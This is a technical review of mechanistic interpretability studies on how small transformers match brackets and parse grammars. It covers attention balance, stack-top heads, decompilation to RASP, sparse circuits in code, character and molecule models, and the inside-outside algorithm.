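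Wen and colleagues proved that a model must satisfy this equation to predict perfectly at every length, provided that every bracket contributes something to the output. They also proved that if the scores satisfy the equation and the first-layer vectors are linearly independent, the model can predict perfectly with some choice of value matrix and six-layer feed-forward block, though balanced scores alone don't guarantee a correct model.

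The paper's layer also differs from the standard GPT layer in normalising the head's output before adding it to the residual stream. The standard layer does the addition first, so what remains after cancellation shrinks towards zero as the string grows, and the converse does not hold.

### Uniform attention and lopsided attention

If the head gives every token the same score, the difference in scores is always zero and the equation holds. The head must then track the brackets through its values alone. In the construction, each combination of bracket type and depth has its own dimension. An opening bracket adds 1 to its dimension, and the matching closing bracket subtracts 1. The table shows this for "[ (", an earlier test string with its letters removed.

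| Token | Depth | Square, level 1 | Round, level 2 | Round, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ( | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ( | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ) | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The totals list every open bracket with its level. Since the current depth is 2, the feed-forward block uses the entry for level 2, a round bracket, to predict ")". Counting by both type and level distinguishes "( [" from "[ (", which counting by type alone can't do. The model in effect has a complete stack, but the stack isn't visible in its attention pattern.

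The first layer can also compute the depths with uniform attention. The model then needs no position encoding, but it does need a start token, because "(" and "( (" would otherwise have the same average. Wen and colleagues trained models with attention fixed to be uniform, and these reached more than 99 per cent accuracy.

Attention can also be heavily lopsided. Suppose the head at the final ")" gives the completed pair weights of 8 and 4, and gives the start token and the two open brackets a weight of 1 each. The pair receives 80 per cent of the attention, although it is irrelevant to the prediction. If the closing bracket's value is −2 instead of −1, the pair still cancels, since 8 × 1 − 4 × 2 = 0. What remains points in the same direction as before, so the prediction is the same, even though the attention weights make it look as if the head picked the wrong bracket.

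### What the small models learned

Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer to see which attention patterns training favours. The training strings had two bracket types, a maximum depth of 4 and fewer than 28 tokens. All the models chose the right closing bracket at least 97 per cent of the time. Most of the second-layer attention patterns were not stack-like, and they varied between models that differed only in their random starting weights.

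The measure of this variation is the sum of squared differences between two models' attention weights on the same string. For 40 starting points and one string of 16 brackets, the average was 2.20 with position encoding and 2.27 without. Randomly generated attention patterns gave 2.85.

A further test used 40 random strings and a slightly different architecture. The first layers were nearly identical across models, with an average difference of 0.047, while the second layers differed by an average of 7.7. Random attention patterns differed by only 3.3, but this is not an upper limit, because random patterns spread attention widely and so resemble one another, whereas trained heads can concentrate on different tokens. In models trained on unfinished strings, for example, some heads attended mostly to the current position and others mostly to the beginning.

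Some of the experiments used a fixed first layer that encoded only each bracket's type and depth. They are weak evidence about whether training avoids stack-like attention, because such models can't produce it on every string. Consider "( ) [ ( )" and "[ ] ( ( )". Both end in a ")" at depth 1, and both contain a round and a square opening bracket at depth 1. The square one is still open in the first string and the round one in the second. Without position information, the head must give these two brackets the same scores in both strings, so it can't favour the open one in both. The models with an ordinary trained first layer are better evidence, and most of their attention patterns weren't stack-like either.

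The models did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 tokens. Wen and colleagues proved an approximate version of the balance condition that helps to explain this. In a nearly perfect model for strings of length N, the uncancelled effect of a matched pair can be at most a constant divided by N, relative to the rest of the output. A string of fewer than 28 tokens contains at most 13 pairs, so training on such strings does little to make the model cancel them exactly.

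The researchers then put up to four nested bracket pairs in front of a string during training and penalised any change in the model's logits for the original string. The penalty reduced the imbalance and improved accuracy on the long strings. Without it, less balanced models tended to do worse on long strings, but this correlation disappeared when the training data included unfinished strings.

The penalty acts on the model's predictions, not its attention. It directly trains the model to ignore completed brackets, which is mainly what the model needs to do on long strings. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that balanced attention was responsible.

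### One weight matrix, two different models

Wen and colleagues also proved that one cannot always tell what a transformer computes from a single weight matrix. They start with a large transformer that has 4L layers and random weights. With high probability, setting some of those weights to zero can make it approximate any given L-layer transformer to any desired accuracy. Half of its layers then compute the approximation, while the other half pass their input along almost unchanged.

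The pass-through layers can be anywhere in the network, so for any weight matrix in the large transformer, there are two ways of zeroing weights that produce models in which this matrix is identical but the behaviour differs. Inspecting only that matrix can't distinguish the two models.

The theorem concerns trimmed random networks, so it doesn't show how often training hides an algorithm in this way. It also rules out only methods that look at one part in isolation. Wen and colleagues say that researchers can still work out a particular model's circuit.

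In one experiment, they trained a one-layer model to copy bracket strings. Its head appeared to attend only to closing brackets, which could mislead because it suggests a role in matching. Copying requires no attention, since the residual stream at each position already contains the token.

### A head that attends to the stack top

Sharma and colleagues also used two-layer models with one head per layer, but on a harder task. Their main setting had 20 bracket types, a maximum depth of 10 and training strings of up to 512 tokens. The models reached between 98.2 and 100 per cent accuracy on closing brackets at least 10 positions after the matching opener.

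First-layer attention was diffuse. In the widest models, when a closing bracket came next, the second-layer head put between 0.98 and 0.997 of its attention on the stack top, compared with about 0.013 under uniform attention. This pattern appeared within the first 5,000 of 500,000 training steps, and accuracy was near its maximum by then.

The researchers then masked the link to the stack top in four models trained on even harder settings. The last two columns below follow from their results and the number of bracket types.

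| Bracket types, maximum depth | Attention on stack top | Accuracy | Accuracy after masking | Accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 18 | 0.986 | 0.9999 | 0.046 | 0.050 |
| 30, 14 | 0.983 | 0.998 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 40, 10 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| 40, 18 | 0.983 | 0.999 | 0.027 | 0.025 |

Accuracy fell by 0.967 on average, almost exactly to chance, so the models evidently had no other usable source of information about the open bracket's type. Masking a random link lowered accuracy by only 0.014, but this is a weak comparison because a random link usually receives very little attention.

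Activation patching helps locate the layer that brings an opening bracket's type to the position where the model predicts the closer. Sharma and colleagues changed the type of an opening bracket so that the model predicted the wrong closer, then restored the original vector at the predicting position. Restoring it just before second-layer attention recovered none of the correct predictions, and restoring it just after recovered all of them. The researchers note that the second result was guaranteed, because nothing after the last attention layer depends on other positions. The first result is more informative because it shows that the first layer had not already brought the bracket's type to that position.

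The stack-top attention also stayed near-perfect on groups of longer and deeper strings, but this isn't comparable to Wen and colleagues' long-string test. The group sizes suggest that the researchers divided up the strings they had fitted their probes on, and the transformer had trained on strings of up to 512 tokens.

Most of the additional training runs produced the same second-layer head, but in one run the first-layer head specialised instead, with similar accuracy. Sharma and colleagues don't explain this. It is puzzling because a first-layer head's input contains only tokens and positions, which don't directly show which brackets are still open.

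### Can the model do without depth?

A probe could also predict nesting depth from the final residual stream. In the main setting, its predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. A second probe, which estimated the distance between brackets in the nesting tree, did much worse. Its correlation was 0.35, and its squared error was larger than that of always predicting the average distance.

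The researchers removed the directions that the probes had found. Removing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy in the harder settings. For distance, they compared the probe's directions with the same number of random ones in the 64-dimensional residual stream.

| Directions removed | Drop in accuracy, distance probe | Drop in accuracy, random |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
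| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that probes can read depth and distance from the residual stream after the final layer, but that neither is necessary there. By that point the head has already found the bracket and copied its type, so removing depth can't change where the head attended.

Another of their results shows that a small drop is weak evidence. They trained a probe to read the type of the stack top from the same residual stream, and it was right every time. Removing the probe's direction hurt predictions far less than masking the attention link did. But the logits are computed only from the final stream, so the model can't predict the right closing bracket unless that stream contains its type. The removal must therefore have left enough of this information behind, and the same could be true of depth.

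In a further test, the researchers intervened earlier, removing the probe's directions from the second-layer head's queries and keys and then recalculating its attention. Removing 8, 16 and 32 dimensions lowered the attention on the stack top by 0.778, 0.816 and 0.890. They infer that the head probably uses the same geometry to find the right bracket, although keeping only those directions also harmed its attention.

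Depth matching would predict this, but the evidence is incomplete because Sharma and colleagues compare these drops with the small effects in the residual stream, not with the effect of removing random directions from queries and keys. Removing random directions was very damaging in the residual stream, so it might be here too. A sharper test would change the depth in the query, for instance from 2 to 3, and check whether the head's attention moves to the open bracket at depth 3.

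### Subject-verb agreement

To see whether the result extends to words, Sharma and colleagues trained the same architecture on sentences from a template. Each sentence had one subject, followed by up to three prepositional phrases whose nouns could be singular or plural. A marker at the end stood for the verb, and the model had to label it singular or plural to match the subject. In "The key near the cabinets", for example, the verb must be singular although the nearest noun is plural.

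Four training runs reached between 99.2 and 99.4 per cent accuracy, however many phrases came between the subject and the verb marker. In three of them, masking the second-layer link from the verb marker to the subject reduced accuracy to about 50 per cent, or chance. In the fourth, some of the information went through the first layer, and accuracy collapsed only when the link was masked in both layers.

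The sentences contain no nested clauses, so the model doesn't need anything like a stack. If the subject always comes first, as the description of the template suggests, the head can attend to a fixed position. A head that always attended to the first noun would be equally accurate for every number of phrases, so equal accuracy doesn't rule out a positional shortcut, although Sharma and colleagues argue that it does. The experiment supports the claim that one attention link can carry the subject's number, but it is much weaker evidence about syntax.

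### Why the two studies differ

Both studies trained transformers of the same depth, with one head per layer and similar widths, but many other details differed.

| | Wen and colleagues | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket types | 2, or 3 in some tests | 20 to 40 |
| Maximum depth | 4, or 8 in some tests | 10 to 18 |
| Length of training strings | under 28 tokens | up to 512 tokens in the main setting |
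| Position encoding | none, or one steadily increasing number | a learned vector for each position |
| What they measured | differences between whole attention patterns | attention to the stack top before a closing bracket |
| Test of whether predictions depend on attention | none on individual links | masking and patching |

Neither paper tests which of these differences matters, so the explanations that follow are conjectures.

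The number of bracket types may matter because cancellation needs more dimensions when there are more types. The construction by Wen and colleagues needs an independent vector for each bracket at each depth and one for the start token, which makes 2kD + 1 vectors for k types and a maximum depth of D. Their task needs 17, which fit easily into a width of 50. The main task of Sharma and colleagues needs 401, but their widest model had 64 dimensions. A model could store the counts in overlapping directions, but attending to the stack top requires far fewer dimensions.

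String length and normalisation could both favour stack-like attention. Under uniform attention, an open bracket in a string of 512 tokens gets about 0.2 per cent of the weight. Wen and colleagues' special layer restores such a weak signal, but the models of Sharma and colleagues rescale only after the addition, so the signal stays weak relative to everything else. Stack-like attention avoids this problem. But normalisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Wen and colleagues also found non-stack-like patterns in standard GPT models.

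A head also needs position information to pick the latest opener at a given depth. Wen and colleagues added a number that increases with position, which changed the attention patterns but barely reduced their variation. They did not try learned position vectors.

The choice of measure may exaggerate the disagreement between models. Wen and colleagues compared models on the 16-bracket string "[ [ [ [ ] ] ] ] ( ( ( ) ) )". At eight positions the current token is an opening bracket, which already gives the answer, and at two positions no bracket is open. The head has to retrieve an earlier bracket only at the other six, so two models could agree at all six and still have very different patterns overall. This can't explain all of the disagreement, because the published attention maps mark the stack top and many heads clearly attend elsewhere.

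Random variation also plays a part. Wen and colleagues compared 40 starting points, while Sharma and colleagues trained only a few models in each setting, and one of those models learned a different circuit. Training Wen and colleagues' models with 2, 5, 10 and 20 bracket types, and changing nothing else, would test the first explanation with little compute.

The theorem and the masking results are consistent, because a head that gives completed pairs almost no weight leaves almost nothing to cancel. Stack-like attention is therefore one way to satisfy the balance condition approximately.

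### Reading a program from the weights

Attention patterns are ambiguous partly because they leave out the values and the feed-forward blocks. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, try to recover the whole computation instead. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Their method has three steps:

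1. They translate the trained weights into a program with a separate variable for each route through the network. This is exact if a linear operation can replace each normalisation step.
2. They delete every line that the predictions don't depend on.
3. Where possible, they replace the remaining matrices and functions with simple named operations, such as "attend to the previous position".

They accept a program if its predictions match the model's at every position in at least 90 per cent of test strings.

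The two-layer models were trained on strings of up to 50 tokens with one bracket type, and tested on strings of up to 150 tokens. At each position, they had to list all the legal next tokens.

| Maximum depth | Layers | Heads per layer | Model's accuracy at 101 to 150 tokens | Program found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 100% | yes |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 100% | no |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 98.3% | yes |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 97.4% | yes |

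The shortest program, for depth 4, has only four lines. It uses uniform attention to find what share of the tokens are opening brackets, closing brackets and the start token. A feed-forward block then applies three rules:

- An opening bracket is legal if openers minus closers is less than four times the start token's share.
- A closing bracket is legal if openers outnumber closers.
- The string may end if the two are equal.

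In a sequence of one start token, two openers and one closer, the start token makes up 1/4 of the tokens, openers 2/4 and closers 1/4. The difference between openers and closers is 1/4, the same as the start token's share, so the depth is 1. Because the start token occurs only once, the model can recover the depth from an average by comparing this difference with the start token's share. This is a trained example of the uniform attention that Wen and colleagues showed was possible, although with one bracket type the model never has to retrieve anything.

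The program for depth 2 gives opening and closing brackets unequal attention, and the feed-forward block and the current token compensate. Huang and colleagues connect this to Wen and colleagues' findings and warn that it could cause errors on much longer strings. But unequal attention isn't necessarily unbalanced, because a larger value can make up for a smaller weight. The program made no errors on strings of up to 150 tokens. The program for depth 12 uses two heads from the first layer and two feed-forward functions, one of which corrects some of the other's mistakes.

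The method produced no program for the depth-3 model because the model relied on normalisation in a way that no linear operation could reproduce. The model was nevertheless perfect at every tested length.

Comparing programs may also reduce the apparent variety between training runs. When Huang and colleagues trained ten models to find the most frequent token in a string, the trimmed models had seven different wiring diagrams but only one program. They did not repeat this comparison for brackets. Doing so with several bracket types could show whether the varied attention patterns that Wen and colleagues found come from different algorithms or from one algorithm with different weights.

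## Closing brackets in small models of code, characters and molecules

The shortest program that Huang and colleagues recovered from a bracket model uses averaging to compare the share of opening brackets in the string with the share of closing ones. Models trained on code, prose or chemical formulas also have to close brackets, but most of their training text isn't brackets, so they may learn a cruder method. Researchers have looked for the attention heads responsible in three such models, but all three have feed-forward blocks, so they don't directly show what attention alone can do.

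### Counting brackets in Python code

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* examines transformers trained on Python code with most of their weights set to zero. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and zeroed the rest. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each part of the network has only a few connections, which a person can trace by hand. The models are small only in their number of nonzero weights. The page for the released model with the nesting circuit, OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, lists 0.4 billion parameters, nearly all of them zeros.

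The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two tokens. In the nesting task, the model reads an unfinished list and chooses between "]" and "]]". After "values = [5, 3" the answer is "]". After "values = 5, 3" the answer is "", a single token that closes both brackets. A plain "]" is rarely right in the second case because a row in the middle of a nested list normally ends with "],", which is a separate token. The task has only one type of bracket, so the model never has to work out which of two types opened last, which counting can't determine.

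To find the circuit, a program searched for the smallest set of parts that could do the task with a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 0.86 for the right token. It fixed every other part at its average output. The researchers then simplified the result by hand and arrived at three steps, with layers numbered from zero:

1. A head in layer 2 has one value dimension that is active at every "[". This is the open-bracket detector.
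2. The same head's queries are almost zero, so it attends equally to every position. It therefore writes the average of the detector over the whole text so far, and two opening brackets produce about twice the signal of one.
3. A head in layer 4 uses this average as its query. If the signal is strong enough, the head raises "]]".

The third step needs a threshold, and the softmax supplies it. In this model each head has an attention sink, a learned extra term in the softmax that absorbs attention but contributes no value. If we treat the whole text as a single position with score s, and the sink has a score of 10, the text's share of the attention is

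e^s / (e^s + e^10)

If a flat list gives s = 7 and a nested list gives s = 14, the text receives 5 per cent of the attention in the first case and 98 per cent in the second. The head is therefore nearly off for flat lists and nearly fully on for nested ones. In the hand-built networks, feed-forward blocks provided this kind of nonlinearity.

The full model uses a late feed-forward block to turn the head's signal into logits. Replacing that step with a linear function raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.00006 per token, compared with 0.00027 for removing the signal, so the block mostly rescales the signal.

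The published diagram has 7 nodes and 4 edges. A node is a single neuron or a single dimension that some part of the network reads or writes, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The diagram is heavily trimmed, since the circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. It also omits 48 neurons and a group of layer-3 attention channels, some of which repeat the averaging and amplify its result. Together these add another 1,217 connections. The researchers say this circuit would probably be hard to trace without the task to guide them.

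### Why long lists break the count

As in the earlier examples of averaging, the signal shrinks as the text gets longer. Suppose "values =" is two tokens and each element is a number followed by a comma, except the last, which has no comma yet. With n elements, the average is 1/(2n + 2) for a flat list and 2/(2n + 3) for a nested list with a single row. The last two columns of the table add 60 tokens of earlier code without brackets.

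| Elements | Flat | Nested | Flat, after 60 tokens | Nested, after 60 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.083 | 0.154 | 0.014 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.087 | 0.012 | 0.024 |
| 20 | 0.024 | 0.047 | 0.010 | 0.019 |
| 40 | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| 70 | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

Without earlier code, a nested list of ten elements gives almost the same average as a flat list of five, so a fixed threshold could barely separate nested lists from flat ones. Earlier code weakens both signals but makes them vary less. A threshold of 0.016 would then work for every flat list and for nested lists of up to 30 elements, but not for longer nested lists.

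The researchers predicted this failure from the circuit and then found it in the complete, unpruned model. As they lengthened nested lists towards 70 elements, the model began to assign a higher probability to "]" than to the right answer, and the signal weakened as well. In their plot, the signal's scale runs only from 0.275 down to 0.100, a much smaller drop than the elevenfold one in the table's third column. Earlier code could explain the difference, as could the averaging head's sink, which acts like a fixed number of extra tokens. A very strong sink would nearly remove the dilution, as the heavily weighted start token did in an earlier example, but this model's sink is evidently too weak to do so.

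Dense models of similar capability fail on long lists too, so forcing weights to zero did not create the weakness. This doesn't prove that dense models contain the same circuit, because they could fail for other reasons. For example, rows of 70 numbers are probably uncommon in the training code. A sharper test would restore the averaged signal to its short-list value inside a long list and check whether the model predicts "]]" again.

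A second attack put the comment "# Don't get distracted: [" above a flat list, and the model closed the list with "]]". The circuit predicts this mistake because it counts two opening brackets. But the bracket in the comment is unclosed, so an exact stack that treated comments like other code would make the same mistake, and the attack doesn't distinguish the circuit from such a stack. A finished list earlier in the file would be a better distractor. The table compares three possible methods, assuming that the total length is otherwise moderate.

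| Method | Long nested list | Flat list after an unclosed "[" | Flat list after a finished list |
|---|---|---|---|
| average of openers | ] (wrong) | ]] | ]] (wrong) |
| average of openers minus closers | ] (wrong) | ]] | ] |
| exact stack | ]] | ]] | ] |

The long lists are evidence against the exact stack, but neither attack distinguishes between the first two methods. The published circuit uses the first method. It never subtracts closing brackets, so what the researchers call nesting depth is a count of opening brackets. Python files contain many finished lists, whose opening brackets would still be counted. Either the model often makes mistakes after these lists, or it has connections that the circuit leaves out.

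### A simpler circuit for quotation marks

The same paper's circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, with no detail omitted. In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark must end with one, and likewise for single marks. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) presents this as one of its clearest examples. It works as follows:

1. The first feed-forward block computes two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
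2. A head in layer 10 uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. Its query is practically constant, so from any later position it attends to the quotation mark and copies its type.
3. The copied sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

This head looks up one token instead of averaging over all of them as the nesting circuit does, so extra words inside the string barely weaken its signal. On the general training text, holding the query constant raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero.

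The task is easy because the input contains only one opening mark. If an earlier string had used the other kind of quotation mark, the nine edges alone would give both opening marks the same score, and their opposite values would cancel. The full model seems to do better. In the researchers' examples from the general training text, the head's output is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero outside strings. The circuit doesn't explain how the signal switches off after a string ends. The researchers chose this node because it was unusually clean, so the examples may make the model look better than it is.

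Some evidence suggests that ordinary models store the type of quotation mark in a similar way. The researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense four-layer one, with learned maps to translate between their internal vectors. When they changed the quotation-type signal in the sparse model from double to single and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model's probability of a single closing mark rose steeply.

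### Can pruning invent a circuit?

OpenAI says that the quotation circuit is sufficient, because it still works when the rest of the model is removed, and necessary, because the model fails without it. A 2026 replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found that a pruned circuit can pass the sufficiency test without reflecting what the full model does.

The replication used sparse models trained on simple English stories. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a "when" clause about a named person, and about 10 nodes were enough to do this. In a nonsense version of the task, the correct answer was "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95 per cent accurate.

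Pruning can change how a head attends. In one case, a head in the full model attended sharply from the last token to the name, but after pruning it attended equally to every token. It still worked because its values were large only at names. The nesting circuit also has uniform attention and a value that is active only at "[", so pruning alone could not show that the full model averages. The failure on long lists is better evidence because it occurred in the full model and was predicted from the circuit.

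The replication also pruned one model 100 times on sentences with a man and a woman. When both people had the same gender, many of the pruned circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability, although the full model gave it 0.81 on average. The sentences used for pruning apparently allowed a shortcut that the full model didn't rely on. But the replication mostly replaced removed nodes with zero instead of their average, which its author suspects made the circuits less faithful. It also didn't examine brackets or quotation marks.

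Another way to avoid task-specific shortcuts is to study one weight at a time on all kinds of text. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* uses a language model to write a short description of when a weight matters and then checks the description on new text. This worked for only 17 to 35 per cent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent in two dense ones.

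### A head that follows the latest bracket

The second model reads one character at a time and has six layers of four heads each. A researcher trained it on texts by Friedrich Nietzsche and looked for heads that copy. For each head, the researcher divided the sum of the real parts of the OV table's eigenvalues by the sum of the eigenvalues' magnitudes, which gives 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive. A head in the last layer scored 0.615, and the next highest scored 0.35.

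The head's OV table looked like a rule for nested parentheses. Attending to "(" raised the scores for both "(" and ")", with an entry of 0.556 for ")", while attending to ")" lowered both scores. If the head also attended to whichever "(" was still open, it could close nested brackets correctly.

The researcher tested this with a few hand-written prompts. In "A (B (C) D", the first "(" is open and the second is closed, but the second received slightly more attention. In two other prompts, one with an unclosed "(" and one with a completed pair, the head again attended to the latest bracket, whether or not it needed closing. The head had an OV circuit that links "(" to ")", but no QK circuit that picks out the open bracket.

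These prompts show where the head attends, but not whether the model predicts the wrong character. In "A (B (C) D", attending to either "(" would raise ")", which is the only legal closing bracket. With this OV table, attending to the latest bracket is a good rule for parentheses that don't nest, because the head raises ")" after "(" and lowers it after ")". The rule fails when an inner pair has just closed and the head attends to its ")", because the head then lowers the ")" that the outer pair still needs.

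Similar prompts with quotation marks showed that the head was behaving as an induction head. Its OV table copies quotation marks more strongly than any other character, which had suggested that it might pair them, but the prompts ruled this out. When the researcher swapped "cat" for "dog" in a repeated phrase, the head's attention moved from "a" to "o", in each case the character that had followed the current one earlier. In some prompts without repetition, most of its attention went to the first position.

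The researcher describes the bracket mechanism as inert, but no ablation supports that. The test used few prompts, and the other 23 heads or the feed-forward blocks could track open brackets. The test does rule out the interpretation that the OV table suggested, since this head doesn't reliably select the bracket that needs closing.

### One head in a model of molecules

Chemists often write molecules as strings in a notation called SMILES. Acetic acid is "CC(=O)O", where the parentheses enclose a side branch. Branches can nest, and matching digits mark where a ring closes. A program can check exactly whether a string is valid, so researchers can count bracket errors automatically.

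Jindal and Ju (2026), in *SMolLM*, trained two small transformers to generate molecules as strings, one character at a time. Each model has a single block, with four attention heads and a feed-forward network, that it runs eight times in a row. The larger model, with 206,000 parameters, generates valid molecules 98.0 per cent of the time, and the smaller one, with 53,000, does so 95.3 per cent of the time.

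In versions of the larger model trained with one pass, 23.0 per cent of the generated strings failed because of brackets, compared with 1.3 per cent with two passes. The two-pass version is in effect a two-layer transformer whose layers share their weights. The extra pass also reduced every other kind of error, so the comparison doesn't show that brackets specifically need composition.

Jindal and Ju tested which heads matter by setting one head's output to zero during one pass and generating 2,000 molecules. They did this for all 32 combinations of head and pass. The table gives the rise in bracket errors, in percentage points, for the most important head, averaged over three training runs.

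| Pass in which the head was off | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +23 | +10 |
| 2 | +17 | +5 |
| 3 | +5 | +2 |
| 4 or later | under 2 | under 2 |

In the larger model, the share of valid molecules fell by the same 23 points when the head was turned off in the first pass, while ring errors and impossible chemical bonds stayed at their usual level. Turning off any other head changed bracket errors by less than 2 points. The important head differed between training runs. The evidence that the damage is specific to brackets is a little weaker than it seems, because each invalid string is counted under only one kind of error, so a bracket error may hide other errors in the same string.

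There is good evidence that the content of the bracket head's output matters, and not just its size. Removing a head that writes a very large vector could disrupt the model whatever the head normally does, but the bracket head had the smallest output of the four heads in the first pass, in all three runs. Removing the head with the largest output did no greater damage.

The other control removed the entire first pass. Bracket errors didn't rise, and validity fell by only 0.5 points. Jindal and Ju take this to mean that the model isn't generally sensitive to interference in early passes, but a simpler explanation is that the model runs seven passes instead of eight. Every pass uses the same weights, so if the first adds nothing, the second receives the original input and does what the first would have done. The bracket head still works in the first of the seven remaining passes. The normal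 model's predictions after its seventh pass give 98.7 per cent valid molecules, which is as good as after the eighth.

So the model works without the first pass, but works less well when the first pass runs without this head. With the head off, the other heads and the feed-forward part still write their results, which may include wrong information about which branches are open, and the later passes evidently can't always correct it. Some of the 23-point drop may therefore come from these errors. Replacing the head's output with its average instead of zero would be a gentler test. Even with the head off, about three-quarters of the molecules were valid.

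The results for the smaller model are harder to interpret. In one training run no single head dominated, and the largest increase in bracket errors was 3 points. Jindal and Ju conclude that the smaller model spreads bracket matching over several heads. But the average over three runs was 10 points, so the other two runs must have averaged between 13 and 14, and they did have a fairly important head. Bracket matching seems to be less concentrated in the smaller model, but the runs differ too much to support a clear contrast between the two sizes.

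The ablation doesn't show what the bracket head computes. A linear probe read the nesting depth with about 99 per cent accuracy after the third pass of the larger model, but either an averaging head or a head that finds the matching "(" could help produce that information.

### What the three tests rule out

| Test | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| longer lists in the Python model | an exact stack that works at any length | whether closing brackets reduce the count |
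| attention on chosen prompts in the prose model | that the head reliably selects the open bracket | whether another part does, and whether predictions suffer |
| turning off one head in the molecule model | that the head is irrelevant to brackets | how it computes its contribution |

Each test would be useful on the other models. Turning off the prose model's head and measuring the loss at closing parentheses would show whether its half-finished mechanism has any effect. Testing the molecule model on longer side branches would show whether its bracket head averages. If it does, bracket errors should rise with branch length even at the same depth.

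None of the three tests required a model to choose between two types of closing bracket. Such a test would distinguish counting open brackets from the stack-top attention that Sharma and colleagues found. For the Python models, it would need prompts with lists inside function calls and function calls inside lists, such as "f(a, [b" and "[a, f(b".

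## Grammars without visible brackets: from trigrams to tree structure

In "f(a, [b", the brackets show where each group starts and what kind of group it is. The words of a sentence also form groups, but no brackets mark them. *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) gives the example "I saw him with the binoculars", where the last three words can describe how I saw him or what he was carrying. Working out which words belong together is called parsing.

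### Why phrases are harder than brackets

A program can match brackets in a single pass from left to right, because each closing bracket completes exactly one pair and later text never changes this. There is therefore only one possible stack of open brackets at every position. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) point out in *Physics of Language Models* that the two brackets in "()" must form a pair wherever they appear.

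With an ambiguous grammar, the words so far may fit several groupings, and a later word may rule some of them out. In *Stack Attention*, DuSell and Chiang (2023) designed two attention layers, one based on machines that follow a single stack and the other on machines that can follow many possible stacks at once. The second can therefore keep several groupings open, and it lets a transformer recognise any context-free language.

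Some grammars are much more ambiguous than others. Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-2 models with only about 100,000 parameters could learn a grammar derived from a collection of parsed English sentences. In that grammar, neighbouring word types often reveal the phrase. They and Parley therefore invented harder grammars.

### A random grammar with hidden phrases

Parley's grammar has three levels of rules and eight symbols at each level. A symbol at the top splits into two or three symbols of the next level, with equal probability. Each of these splits in the same way, and the third split produces the tokens. Sentences therefore have between 8 and 27 tokens, and their trees can have 1,872 shapes.

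Each symbol has 2 two-way rules and 16 three-way rules, which Parley drew at random when creating the grammar. No two symbols have rules with the same result, so a model that has found a phrase can identify the hidden symbol above it. The hard part is finding the phrases, because if "a b c" is a valid three-token phrase, there is a one in four chance that "b c" is also a valid two-token phrase.

Parley trained GPT-2-style transformers with 3, 6 and 12 layers, all with feed-forward blocks, and tested whether they could predict the last token of a sentence from all the tokens before it. In the test sentences, every split is three-way. Only one training sentence in 8,192 has this tree shape, so Parley describes it as practically unseen in training, but the last checkpoint he studied came after about 268 million sentences, of which about 33,000 would have had it. There are roughly 4 × 10^16 ways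 to generate such a sentence, so memorisation can't explain good predictions.

### The inside-outside algorithm

The best possible prediction has to weigh every tree that fits the text. The inside-outside algorithm does this without listing the trees. Suppose a sentence begins "x y a b" and only the fifth token is missing. Two rules could supply it, Q → a b c and T → b d. In an invented grammar, the relevant rules have these probabilities:

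| Rule | Probability |
|---|---|
| S → P Q | 0.6 |
| S → R T | 0.4 |
| P → x y | 0.5 |
| R → x y a | 0.25 |
| Q → a b c | 0.5 |
| T → b d | 0.5 |

1. The inside pass works upwards from the tokens. For each stretch of text, it computes the probability that a given symbol would generate it. P generates "x y" with probability 0.5, and R generates "x y a" with probability 0.25.
2. The outside pass works downwards from S. For each symbol and stretch, it computes the probability of everything outside that stretch. For Q over the last three tokens this is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and for T over the last two it is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1.
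3. The two rules pass these weights on to the missing token. "c" gets 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and "d" gets 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the prediction is 75 per cent "c" and 25 per cent "d".

If the grammar had no rule R → x y a, the ending "b d" would still look possible from the nearby tokens, but its outside weight would be zero, so "c" would be certain. The outside pass removes groupings that fit locally but not in the sentence as a whole.

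For two-way rules, the general formula for the inside pass is

inside(A, i, j) = Σ p(A → B C) · inside(B, i, k) · inside(C, k+1, j)

where the sum covers all pairs of symbols B and C and all places k to split the stretch from i to j. Long stretches reuse the results for shorter ones, a technique called dynamic programming. Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, proved that the algorithm gives the best possible predictions of a hidden word in text from such a grammar. Parley uses it as the standard for his models.

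### From trigrams to trees

The loss of Parley's models fell in steps, with long plateaus between them. He could calculate the level of each plateau from the grammar.

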